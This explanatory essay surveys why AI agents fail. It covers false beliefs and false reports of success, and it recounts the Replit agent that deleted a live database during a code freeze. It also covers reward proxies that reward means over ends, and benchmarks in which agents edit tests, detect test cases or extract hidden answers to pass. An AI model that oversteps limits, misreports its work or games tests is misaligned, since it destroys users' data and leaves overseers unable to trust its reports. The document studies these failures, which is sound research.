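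The remedy may be the same in either case. Song and colleagues changed the tools rather than the models, for example by adding the total number of records and the number retrieved so far to a response. GPT-4.1's failures to find the information it needed fell from 10 to 0 over 30 medical tasks. In the file system, they made the command for changing folders return the new location and its contents, and GPT-4.1 lost track of its location in one task instead of three.

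Justification also comes in degrees, which matters more for practical reasoning than for theoretical reasoning. Because `mkdir` almost always works, an agent that has just run it and seen no error can reasonably be fairly confident, say 98 percent, that the folder exists. That is enough for writing a note about what to do next, but not for moving the only copies of someone's files. If `mkdir` did fail silently, it was reasonable for Gupta's agent to expect the folder to be there, but the agent was wrong to treat this as certain just before a step that it could not undo.

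### How much failure false beliefs explain

Zhao and colleagues have the broadest evidence. They collected runs by seven models from 2025 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and studied 1,184 failed runs. For each, they identified the decisive error, the one that determined the failure, and classified its cause. A language model drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed the whole run and settled them. The two reviewers agreed well (κ between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels).

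They attribute 57.9 percent of the decisive errors to *epistemic* causes, meaning that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. Another 32.8 percent came from a lack of knowledge or ability, and 9.4 percent from obstacles in the environment. The largest single cause, at 30.7 percent, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment.

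The 57.9 percent includes the 14.9 percent of failures in which the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement, which it can do without believing anything false about the world. Leaving those out gives about 43 percent. But Zhao and colleagues classified gaps in the agent's knowledge, which caused 24 percent of the errors, under ability, and an agent that doesn't know how a tool works will often have a false belief about it. The share of failures due to false beliefs could therefore be anywhere from about 43 to 67 percent, depending on how many of those gaps count.

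The researchers conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse information than because the task is beyond their abilities. I would give this contrast less weight because using information well is itself an ability.

Song and colleagues found that models which made simple comparison and arithmetic errors in the middle of a task performed the same operations correctly when given only the relevant facts. The other material in their context seems to have been enough to cause the errors.

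These errors are hard to correct because they often happen well before they become visible. Half of the failed runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7, out of a median length of 27 steps. The typical agent then had one step to recover before the point of no return, after which no run in the sample recovered. Visible signs of trouble appeared around step 16. Among successful runs, 71 percent recovered from at least one error. Agents responded to an error signal before the point of no return in 92 percent of successful runs and 37 percent of failed ones. This difference may partly reflect attentiveness, but agents in the failed runs also had less opportunity to respond because the signal often came too late.

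Wang and colleagues examined individual beliefs instead of whole runs. They gave 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro to four open-weight models, whose parameters are public and whose full reasoning researchers can read. From the resulting 400 runs, they extracted 76,537 claims that could be checked against the original code, the task description or a library's documentation. A second agent checked the claims and refuted 11.2 percent of them. People reviewed a sample of the refutations and upheld 86.3 percent, so at least 9.6 percent of the claims were probably false.

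The agents understood their instructions better than the code. About 5.5 percent of their claims about what the task required were false, compared with 13.5 percent of their claims about how the existing code behaved and 14.7 percent of their claims about what a proposed fix would achieve. About one in nine confirmed errors involved a wrong or nonexistent object, while most misdescribed something real. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a function to reject invalid settings and claimed that the program would call it automatically when loading settings. The program called such functions only for top-level sections of the settings, so it never called the new one and accepted the invalid settings.

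Most false claims did no harm. Of the runs that solved the task, 96.7 percent contained false claims, but the agent either corrected itself later or wrote a patch that did not depend on them. The newer models solved more tasks than their predecessors but made a larger total number of false claims, apparently because they reasoned longer and about harder questions. Counting an agent's false beliefs is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will fail.

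Even so, Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to at least one false claim. To test the connection, they replayed each run up to the moment before submission and sent the agent a message correcting one claim. In 162 of 182 such replays (89 percent), the agent fixed the defect linked to that claim. Only 21 of the replays solved the whole task, because other defects remained. (The tests also missed some of the repairs.)

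The 89 percent shows that the agents could have avoided the defects with the right information. The researchers also take it as confirmation that the false claims caused the defects. But the correction points the agent to the part of the patch that needs work, and this hint could help even if the false claim didn't cause the defect. Sending an equally specific hint that leaves the false claim uncorrected would help separate the two explanations. The researchers found no false claim behind the other 61 incorrect patches. Some of those agents reasoned correctly but left part of their conclusion out of the code.

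### False reports of success

An agent can pass a false belief on to people when it reports on its work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that falsely reported success, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one. Agents made such reports in nearly half of their failures on airline and retail tasks. The share varied by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In separate tasks involving personal apps, agents built on older models claimed success in 75.8 percent of the failures where they explicitly said whether they had succeeded.

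In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, the share was only 3 percent. The customer's ability to check may explain the low share, but Advani had only one set of tasks of this kind and cautions that it may differ from the rest in other ways.

An agent's false report of success does not prove that it believes it succeeded. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the requested action should have worked and then state that it had, which looks like self-persuasion. Zhao and colleagues found that agents supported their claims with fabricated evidence in 26 percent of failed runs, mostly after the run could no longer succeed. These cases are harder to interpret as self-persuasion, because an agent that fabricates evidence may well have information showing that it has failed.

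It is unclear whether agents held false beliefs in the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied. When agents had skipped files, 52.8 percent of their reports claimed a complete review and another 27.5 percent did not mention the gap. The agents' context contained a record of which files they had opened. They may have lost track of it, or they may have written the kind of report that would follow a complete review. The researchers deliberately defined overclaiming so that they would not have to decide between these explanations.

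The effect on the report's reader is the same. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, so a maintainer who trusts the claim ends up with a false belief about the code. The reader may also be another agent. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents (copies it delegates work to) without verifying them.

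### When a check is worth its cost

Gupta's agent could have listed the contents of the parent folder before moving anything. Whether a check like this is worthwhile depends on its *value of information*, which is the expected benefit of learning something before acting. Suppose the folder exists with probability 0.98, moving the files into a missing folder causes a loss of 1,000, and checking causes a loss of 1. Acting without checking has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If the check is always right and the agent can easily create a missing folder, checking reduces the expected loss by 19, from 20 to 1.

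More generally, let *p* be the probability that the belief is true, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is false, *c* the cost of a check, and *d* the probability that the check detects a false belief:

gain from checking = (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* − *c*

With a perfect check (*d* = 1) and the costs above, the agent should check unless it is more than 99.9 percent sure. The decision also depends on *d*. In the website example, checking for an error code might have had a *d* of zero, because the command could succeed without taking the agent anywhere. Asking another language model to read the transcript is not much better at catching false reports of success. Advani tested five models with several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, apparently because confident closing messages misled them. The agent should instead check the folder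 or database directly.

The answer also changes with the agent's confidence and with how much it stands to lose:

| Probability that the folder exists | Loss if it does not | Expected cost of not checking | Gain from a perfect check costing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.9999 | 1,000 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.98 | 10 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The second row shows how overconfidence persists. An agent that is 99.99 percent sure will calculate that checking isn't worth the effort. If it is right only 98 percent of the time, it gives up 19 on average every time it skips the check, and it never gathers the evidence that would correct its estimate. The agent's certainty is therefore a bad guide to when it should check. It would do better with a fixed rule, such as always confirming the destination before moving files.

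The third row may help explain why agents skip checks that seem obviously worthwhile. In a training exercise or a benchmark, a destroyed folder usually means one failed task, after which the developers reset the environment. An agent trained under those conditions may have learned to act as if *L* were 10. This is speculation, but it fits some of what researchers have observed. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left a known side effect in one of its patches, remarking that "tests won't check". When time or length is limited, checking also leaves less room for the task itself. Song and colleagues allowed 20 turns per task, so each check used a twentieth of them.

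The agents in Smyth and colleagues' study skipped some files, apparently because they stopped reading once they had enough to write a plausible report. Lack of space does not explain the omissions, since all of the skipped files fit in the context. The agents could also have read more, because they covered more files when the instructions required them to delegate parts of the review.

Checking every claim would also be a mistake. Of the 76,537 claims in their data, Wang and colleagues linked 182 false ones to a defect, or about one in 420, so checking every claim is worthwhile only if finding one of those 182 is worth the effort of about 420 checks. About one in seven of the sampled refutations was mistaken, and an agent that believed one of these would abandon a true claim. Gathering more information also takes up space. When Song and colleagues' medical agents began retrieving full patient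 histories, their failures fell from 11 to 5 over 30 tasks with GPT-4.1, but costs rose by 29 to 33 percent, and four of the remaining failures came from running out of room.

Wang and colleagues suggest mainly checking the claims that the final patch relies on and those that the agent marks as uncertain. One of their agents had to stop ordinary users from creating certain reserved tags on a discussion forum. It considered whether capital letters mattered, wrote "Probably exact", and didn't check. The forum converts every tag to lowercase before storing it, so anyone could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". The agent could have found this out by reading the code that stores tags.

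Limiting the damage from a destructive action often takes less effort than checking every belief behind it. If an agent copies files before moving them and a folder turns out to be missing, it can restore the files in a few minutes, even if it didn't anticipate the problem. The copy also protects against false beliefs the agent would never have thought to check, such as the belief that a temporary folder contains no junctions. The copy has to be kept where the same mistaken command cannot reach it.

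## Misjudging what the task is for

Checks and backup copies protect an agent against false beliefs about files and folders, but they don't help when the agent knows exactly what its commands will do and is pursuing the wrong goal. Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends on whether reasoning can determine what goal an agent should pursue.

### Can an agent reason about ends?

Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means suggests that reasoning starts once the end is in place. The stronger Humean view, named after David Hume, holds that reason serves desires and cannot produce or condemn them on its own. On this view, a person can use reason to work out that a coat would keep out the cold, or to correct a desire for a coat that rests only on a false belief that it is snowing, but not to establish that they should want to be warm. Wallace and Kiesewetter ask whether the norms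 of practical reasoning let us criticize our ends or are exclusively instrumental.

*Deliberation is of Ends* (Kolnai, 1962) holds that we deliberate about ends. *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins, 1980) argues that this view is compatible with Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means, not ends. The Greek phrase translated as "means" is closer to "what is toward the end", which Wiggins says can cover two things. One is a cause that produces a settled end, as a drug relieves pain. The other is a constituent, something that counts in itself as part or all of the end. For someone who wants a good holiday, a train ticket is a cause, while a week of walking in the hills would be a constituent. Choosing walking over a beach is reasoning about the end, because it makes a vague aim specific enough to act on.

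In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, the philosopher Henry Richardson asks how people can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily when their other ends, which may conflict, affect how best to specify it. He extends his answer to ultimate ends, which people value solely for their own sake, and Humeans resist this step most.

That dispute mostly doesn't matter for a maintenance agent, because repairing a build is nobody's ultimate end. The maintainer already has desires, and the agent has to work out what would satisfy them. A Humean can agree that the agent may do this well or badly.

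A request to fix the build could mean getting a passing result by morning, restoring the old total, or making the program charge what customers owe. The agent can't choose among these goals by searching for the best means, because each goal has a different one. Rewriting the test is best for the first, patching the code for the second, and finding out which total is right for the third. The agent can narrow the request by considering what else the maintainer evidently wants. The company sends the program's invoices to customers, so a correct total is part of what it means for the billing program to work, while a passing test is only a sign that it does.

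### Three failures and a defective request

An agent *misreads a request* when it adopts a goal that the user did not have in mind and that a better reading would have ruled out. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a developer who asked why one slide was showing in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides to a narrower shape. The developer wanted the whole presentation in wide landscape and had only asked for an explanation.

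An agent *misses an unstated requirement* when it understands the request but overlooks a condition that a correct result must meet and the user left out. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug in OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. The program removed spaces at the edges of values when importing tab-separated files, even if the user had switched that option off. The same part of the program handles comma-separated files, and the right repair leaves their handling unchanged, but the bug report did not include this requirement.

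An agent *underweights a constraint* when it knows about a limit but gives it too little weight compared with finishing the job. The maintenance agent might note that it needs approval to edit tests, then edit one without approval because the build is due in an hour.

The first two failures involve a false or missing belief, so they are not sharply distinct from the previous kind of failure. Here, though, the belief is about what to aim at. An agent that misreads a request can test its work thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because it is testing against the wrong aim. An agent can also underweight a constraint without holding any false belief.

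Sometimes the request itself is wrong. Suppose the maintainer, who hasn't heard of the new tax rule, tells the agent to restore the old total, and it does. One test is whether a careful reader with the same request, files and chance to ask questions would have done better. If the repository contained a notice about the rule, the agent missed something. If nobody involved could have known about the rule, the agent did its job and the request was defective. Many cases fall in between, where the files don't mention the rule but a question might have led the maintainer to look into it. Whether the agent should have asked then depends on the stakes.

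### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to find out where agents first go wrong. It has 163 tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from 31 Python and Java projects. The researchers interviewed ten experienced engineers to learn what kinds of omission to look for. For each task, they then reconstructed the requirements missing from the original request, using the code, the discussion around the change, and the developers' solution and its tests. A language model drafted the lists of missing requirements, and two of the researchers reviewed every entry. The average task had 4.5 unstated requirements.

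They then ran three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six recent models each, twice on every task. The agents solved 31.5 percent of the tasks on average. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the record of each failed run with the reconstructed requirements and plan, and assigned the failure to the earliest stage at which the agent departed from them. Its labels matched the consensus of human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled runs.

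Failures to understand the requirements were the most common kind for most combinations of agent and model. They made up 24.5 to 46.0 percent of all runs, including successful ones, compared with 7.4 to 37.4 percent for failures in writing the code and 5.5 to 17.8 percent for failures in planning.

The rule for assigning stages favors this result, because an agent that misses a requirement and also writes faulty code counts only as having missed the requirement, even if the faulty code alone would have made it fail. The reconstruction also drew on material the agents never saw, including the finished solution. The researchers checked each requirement against evidence in the repository, but a choice that seems implied to someone who has seen the solution may have been one of several reasonable choices for the agent.

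Most of the gaps also don't seem to concern what the task was for. Agents picked up the intent and scope of a request more reliably than anything else on the lists. They did worse on matters closer to the code. Codex, for instance, covered only about 42 percent of the points about how the project organizes its code and what its data structures mean. These rates cover all runs, so they don't show which gaps caused the failures, but they suggest that many "requirement failures" had more to do with not knowing a project's conventions than with mistaking the aim.

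This helps reconcile the result with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that agents make fewer false claims about their instructions than about the code. An agent that never considers comma-separated files makes no claim about them, so a count of false claims does not include the omission.

The software around the model also affects how an agent fails. With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex solved 40.5 percent of tasks and Claude Code 39.3 percent. But requirement failures accounted for 26.4 percent of Codex's runs and 40.5 percent of Claude Code's, while Codex failed more often at writing and checking code. An operator who saw only the success rates would have no reason to treat the two differently.

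### What developers object to

Agents in benchmarks work alone, so nobody tells them when they have misunderstood the task. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions in which real developers worked with coding agents across 1,639 repositories, in a code editor or on the command line. They looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, which they call "misalignment", using the word loosely. A language model proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass removed almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two human reviewers judged 93 percent of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

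An episode could have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had set | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.9% |

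These percentages are shares of episodes, so they do not mean that agents broke a constraint in 38 percent of sessions.

In 44.1 percent of the episodes where the agent misread the developer, the request had left out something important. One developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. It is hard to assign blame because the request was short and the agent's reading was a possible one. The figure is also uncertain, since causes were among the hardest labels to assign and the two human reviewers agreed on only 65 percent of them.

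The data on constraint violations do not establish that agents underweight limits, although these violations look like the clearest evidence of it. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.7 percent of them to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, a category they use when no more specific cause explains the case. That category would include an agent that weighed the rule and overrode it, and it might also include one that lost track of the rule during a long session.

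One of their examples shows how the categories overlap. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent changed the configuration in a way that replaced the store of user accounts, which by the developer's account destroyed existing users' data. A later change would have deleted the store again. Tang and colleagues class the episode as a constraint violation, but they describe the constraint as one the agent should have inferred once the data loss became visible. The first deletion looks more like a missed requirement that no one would think to state. The agent had much less excuse for the second attempt, which came after the developer's furious reply.

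Because the study relies on visible corrections, its ranking probably over-represents constraint violations relative to faulty code. A developer who sees a small coding error may fix it in the editor without comment, but tends to complain when an agent breaks an explicit rule. The same reliance weakens the study's finding that developers had to push back in 91.5 percent of the episodes with a visible resolution. An episode entered the data only if a developer objected, so most cases in which an agent noticed its own mistake first could not be counted.

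In almost all the episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Eleven of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority.

### The Replit code freeze

The best-known case of this kind happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform turns plain-language descriptions into programs. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions told the agent to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles.

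80 Level quotes the agent's explanation from Lemkin's screenshots. The agent said it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty and had run `npm run db:push`, which it thought was safe because Drizzle, the database software, had reported "No changes detected".

The wording of the freeze makes it unlikely that the agent thought it covered edits to the program but not commands to the database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and Lemkin called it a freeze on code and actions.

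Or the agent might have understood the freeze but been wrong about what the command would do. If `db:push` had nothing to change, running it would hardly have broken a rule against changes. The remark about Drizzle's message fits this reading.

The third possibility is that the agent knew the freeze applied but discounted it because an apparently empty database seemed to need urgent repair. Its record during freezes gives this some support. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters that failed to stop unauthorized changes during freezes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin as writing on July 20 that the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one.

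The agent's account can't settle which of the last two explanations is right. Like the Gemini agent's confession, it came after the event, and part of it answered a question in which Lemkin had already called the deletion unauthorized. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he then restored it. Its account is also odd, because it says it saw an empty database *before* running the command that it blames for emptying it. Either the earlier queries wrongly came back empty or something else had already removed the data. Someone with access to the system could remove Drizzle's message and rerun the agent from just before the command. If the agent then left the database alone, the false belief was probably responsible.

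The two explanations overlap in one respect. People declare a freeze so that the safety of their data does not depend on anyone's opinion that a particular change is harmless. An agent that exempts a command because it considers the command safe has missed that purpose, though it understood the wording of the freeze. If the Replit agent did this, it misjudged what the constraint was for, even if its belief about Drizzle was sincere and reasonable.

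The freeze was only text in the agent's context, and SaaStr concedes that the platform had no way to enforce it. Lemkin also wrongly believed that the test and live versions of his app used separate databases. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separate databases would have protected the records under any of the three explanations, as long as the agent had no access to the live one.

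### When to ask

An agent that is unsure what a request means should ask if, as with checking a folder, the expected loss from guessing is larger than the loss from asking. Suppose the agent in the pagination example was 70 percent confident in its reading, rebuilding the page would take 20 minutes, and a question would take two minutes of the developer's time. Guessing would lose 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. At 95 percent confidence, guessing would lose one minute on average, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even point is 90 percent confidence.

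It is less clear how much asking helps in practice. The sessions that Tang and colleagues studied show that gaps in requests lead to trouble, but not that a question would have prevented it. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents nobody to ask, so, as they acknowledge, they could not measure the effect of human feedback. They describe another benchmark, Dialogue SWE-Bench, in which researchers delete critical details from a request and see whether an agent can recover them by talking to a simulated user. The simulated user already has the missing details, but a real developer may never have thought about them. In that case, the developer has to make a decision when asked that they would otherwise have made later or not at all.

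Questions also annoy people. The constraint violations in Tang and colleagues' data include cases where agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, where tasks took 8.5 minutes on average, an agent that asked about every unstated requirement would typically interrupt the user four or five times per task. The repository already contains many of the answers, so it makes sense for an agent to read the files first and ask only when two plausible interpretations of the task call for different actions and nothing in the files favors either.

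Under a freeze like Lemkin's, the agent should not weigh whether asking is worthwhile, because the user has already decided that it must ask. An agent that reconsiders this each time is treating the instruction as optional.

### Values without a common scale

In the pagination example, rework and interruptions are both measured in minutes. Other considerations may have no shared unit, and then it is unclear what it means to give a constraint "too little weight". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise this objection to using a single number to represent what people value. They describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may have a *preferential gap*, meaning they prefer neither option but don't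 regard the two as equally good. If the options were exactly equal, a small bonus added to one should decide the choice. In a preferential gap it does not, and few people would make this choice because one country offered a slightly better apartment.

A function that assigns one number to each option cannot represent a gap in preferences, because any two numbers are equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences. They suggest representations that allow for these, such as a separate score for each value or a range instead of a single number. Another possibility is to keep some values within fixed limits while maximizing the rest. An agent built that way would treat a freeze as a limit and look for the best action that changes nothing, without weighing the freeze against the benefits of finishing.

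A defender of expected value can reply that the agent has to do something, and that whatever it does trades one value against another, whether or not anyone writes down the rate. Refusing to fix a rate can also leave the agent worse off. Suppose it has no preference between a fast release and a thorough review, and none between the review and a slightly worse version of the release. It might swap the original release for the review, and then the review for the worse release. Fixed limits do not avoid the trade-off either. Almost any command has some tiny chance of changing something, so an agent that refused all risk of breaking a freeze could do almost nothing, and one that accepts a small risk is trading that risk against the benefit of acting.

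The reply about swaps is weaker than it seems, because an agent can protect itself by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. The reply about fixed limits is stronger, but it doesn't settle who should decide the trade-off. A user who declares a freeze is claiming that decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and regard them as approximations of what people prefer.

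The approximation matters most when two options are close. In the nightly build example, patching was worth 6.4 and asking was worth 6, after subtracting 4 from 10 for the interrupted morning. If the maintainer could say only that the right amount to subtract is between 2 and 6, asking would be worth between 4 and 8, and the comparison with patching would be unsettled. A defender would treat the range as uncertainty about the true value, average it to 4, and patch. Someone who believes in gaps would object that averaging assumes a true value exists.

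When the user's own values don't settle a choice, reading more of the repository won't settle it either, and the agent does best to lay out the options and let the user pick. A defender of expected value would usually recommend the same thing if asking takes little time or effort. But if the build fails at three in the morning and nobody answers, the defender would have the agent estimate the weights and take the option with the highest sum, while someone who believes the user's values have gaps would let it take either one, provided that no other available option is better.

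## Treating a means as an end

An agent treats a means as an end when it pursues something for its own sake that is worth pursuing only for its results, even when those results no longer follow. The maintenance agent would do this if it pursued a passing build without regard to the invoices. Working toward a means isn't an error in itself. The error shows only when the agent can achieve the means without the end, as it can when changing a number in the test would make it pass.

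An agent can make this error while it reasons. Suppose it sets out to correct the invoices, starts by trying to fix the failing test, and after thirty turns of failed patches is working only on the test. It has stopped considering the invoices, though it need not have concluded that a passing test makes the code correct. A reminder might be enough to correct the error.

Training can also introduce this error. Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. If they reward passing tests, the agent may come to aim at passing tests, and a reminder about invoices would give it no reason to change its behavior. Then the developers have rewarded the means as if it were the end, and the agent's reasoning may be faultless.

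### How a small reward goes wrong

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly assumes she likes them, it will cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use this example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* to introduce a mathematical model in which even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible behavior.

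The model has three states: a common state, an instrumental goal and a terminal goal. In the common state and at the instrumental goal, the agent chooses at each step whether to move or stay. If it moves from the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always takes it to the terminal goal, and from there it always returns to the common state. The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large number *M* at the terminal goal. The best policy is the one with the highest average reward per step over an unlimited run.

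Let *M* be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one at each goal, so a round takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the developers train the agent on a proxy reward that is correct except that it gives 5 at the instrumental goal, because getting there is progress. A full round earns 105 under the proxy, but an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 5 at every step.

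| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

The agent that maximizes the proxy stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets the lowest true reward available. The bonus is only a twentieth of the terminal reward of 100, but the agent can collect the bonus on every step and the terminal reward only once in 102 steps. If the other two proxy rewards are correct, staying earns the most proxy reward whenever the proxy reward for the instrumental goal exceeds ε*M*/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 here. If *M* were 20 and ε were 1/15, the threshold would be 1.25, and a bonus of a twentieth of *M* would be too small to make the agent stay.

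The general result concerns proxies that mix the reward of a state with its *value*, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, relative to the average. In the example, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, but its value is 97 higher than that of the common state because the payoff of 100 is one step away. Under a proxy made of 95 percent reward and 5 percent value, the instrumental goal scores about 3.9, and a share of value just above 2 percent is enough to make staying there the best policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the share of value, staying becomes best once *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

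Such mixtures can arise when developers learn a reward from people's choices. Developers commonly ask people to compare short clips of behavior, and assume that they prefer the clip in which more reward is collected. But people also look ahead, and may prefer a clip that ends just short of the goal to one that ends far away. If each clip shows a single step and people judge it partly by the value of where it ends, the procedure learns the value and uses it as the reward. Staying at the instrumental goal is then the best policy in this model for almost any *M* above 1, when ε is small. With longer clips, the procedure learns a mixture.

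### How often the assumptions hold

The model depends on an environment in which the agent cannot often return to the high-reward state but can often return to a state with little reward and high value. The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur in more complex environments, but acknowledge that their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for learned rewards in real settings.

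Video games provide the clearest actual cases. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded hitting targets along the course, the agent drove in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the lap. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns part of its reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, an early step in treatment. A cured patient would leave and earn it no more reward, so the therapist keeps assigning one-minute exercises.

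The end is easier to specify in chess than in most jobs. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that a player cares about the queen only insofar as it helps to win, and that designers can express this exactly with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position.

The first feature is probably common, because many jobs end once they are done. The second seems rarer, since the agent must be able to repeat the intermediate step indefinitely and earn credit each time. A coding agent with a limited number of turns and a single grade at the end cannot do this, but a service that runs for months and earns credit for daily activity might. Designers can also reward progress safely with a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The agent gains credit for getting closer to the goal and loses it again for moving away, so it earns nothing by going in circles.

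An agent that games a test therefore doesn't fit the model exactly. In the model, the agent stops at a step that would have led to the end. An agent that games a test reaches that step in a way that doesn't lead to the end, because passing a wrong test is no longer evidence of correct code once the agent has written the code to fit it. The two cases still have the same cause if the agent games tests because its developers rewarded the means.

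### Tests that contradict the specification

Correct code usually passes its tests, so success doesn't reveal whether an agent was aiming to write correct code or just to pass the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated these aims by altering the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification. If the specification implied that a function should return 2, for example, a test might require 3, so no honest solution could pass. The researchers told the agents to stop and explain any contradiction, and not to change the code just to fit the tests.

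On repairs to real codebases, GPT-5 passed the impossible tests in 76 percent of tasks when one expected value was wrong and in 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming problems with one wrong value, it did so in only 2.9 percent. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls and changed its answer on the second. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any piece of text.

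Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of harder ones, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the codebase. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports the opposite tendency for eight models on twenty tasks, where more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. If those twenty tasks were solvable, that may explain the difference, since an agent that can solve a task honestly has little reason to cheat. The same study also shows how easily an observer can overcount cheating. In one task, every model searched the system's installed packages. The task was to repair a build system, so inspecting its configuration was part of the job, but the searches looked like hunting for answers.

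Since these are 2025 models, a later repeat is more informative about current ones. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that matched the specification and one that contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts under varying conditions.

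| Model | Attempts in which it cheated | Share of those in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

The two Claude models reported the contradiction in 238 of their 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol never edited the test file. It changed its own solution until the wrong test passed, then accurately reported that all five tests passed. Because the models behaved differently, the task alone is unlikely to explain the behavior, although the tasks were so small that the results may not carry over to long jobs.

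### Scoring a model that cheats

Evaluators have a similar problem, because they want a test score only as evidence about a model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

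METR (2026) detected cheating by one model at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

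The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

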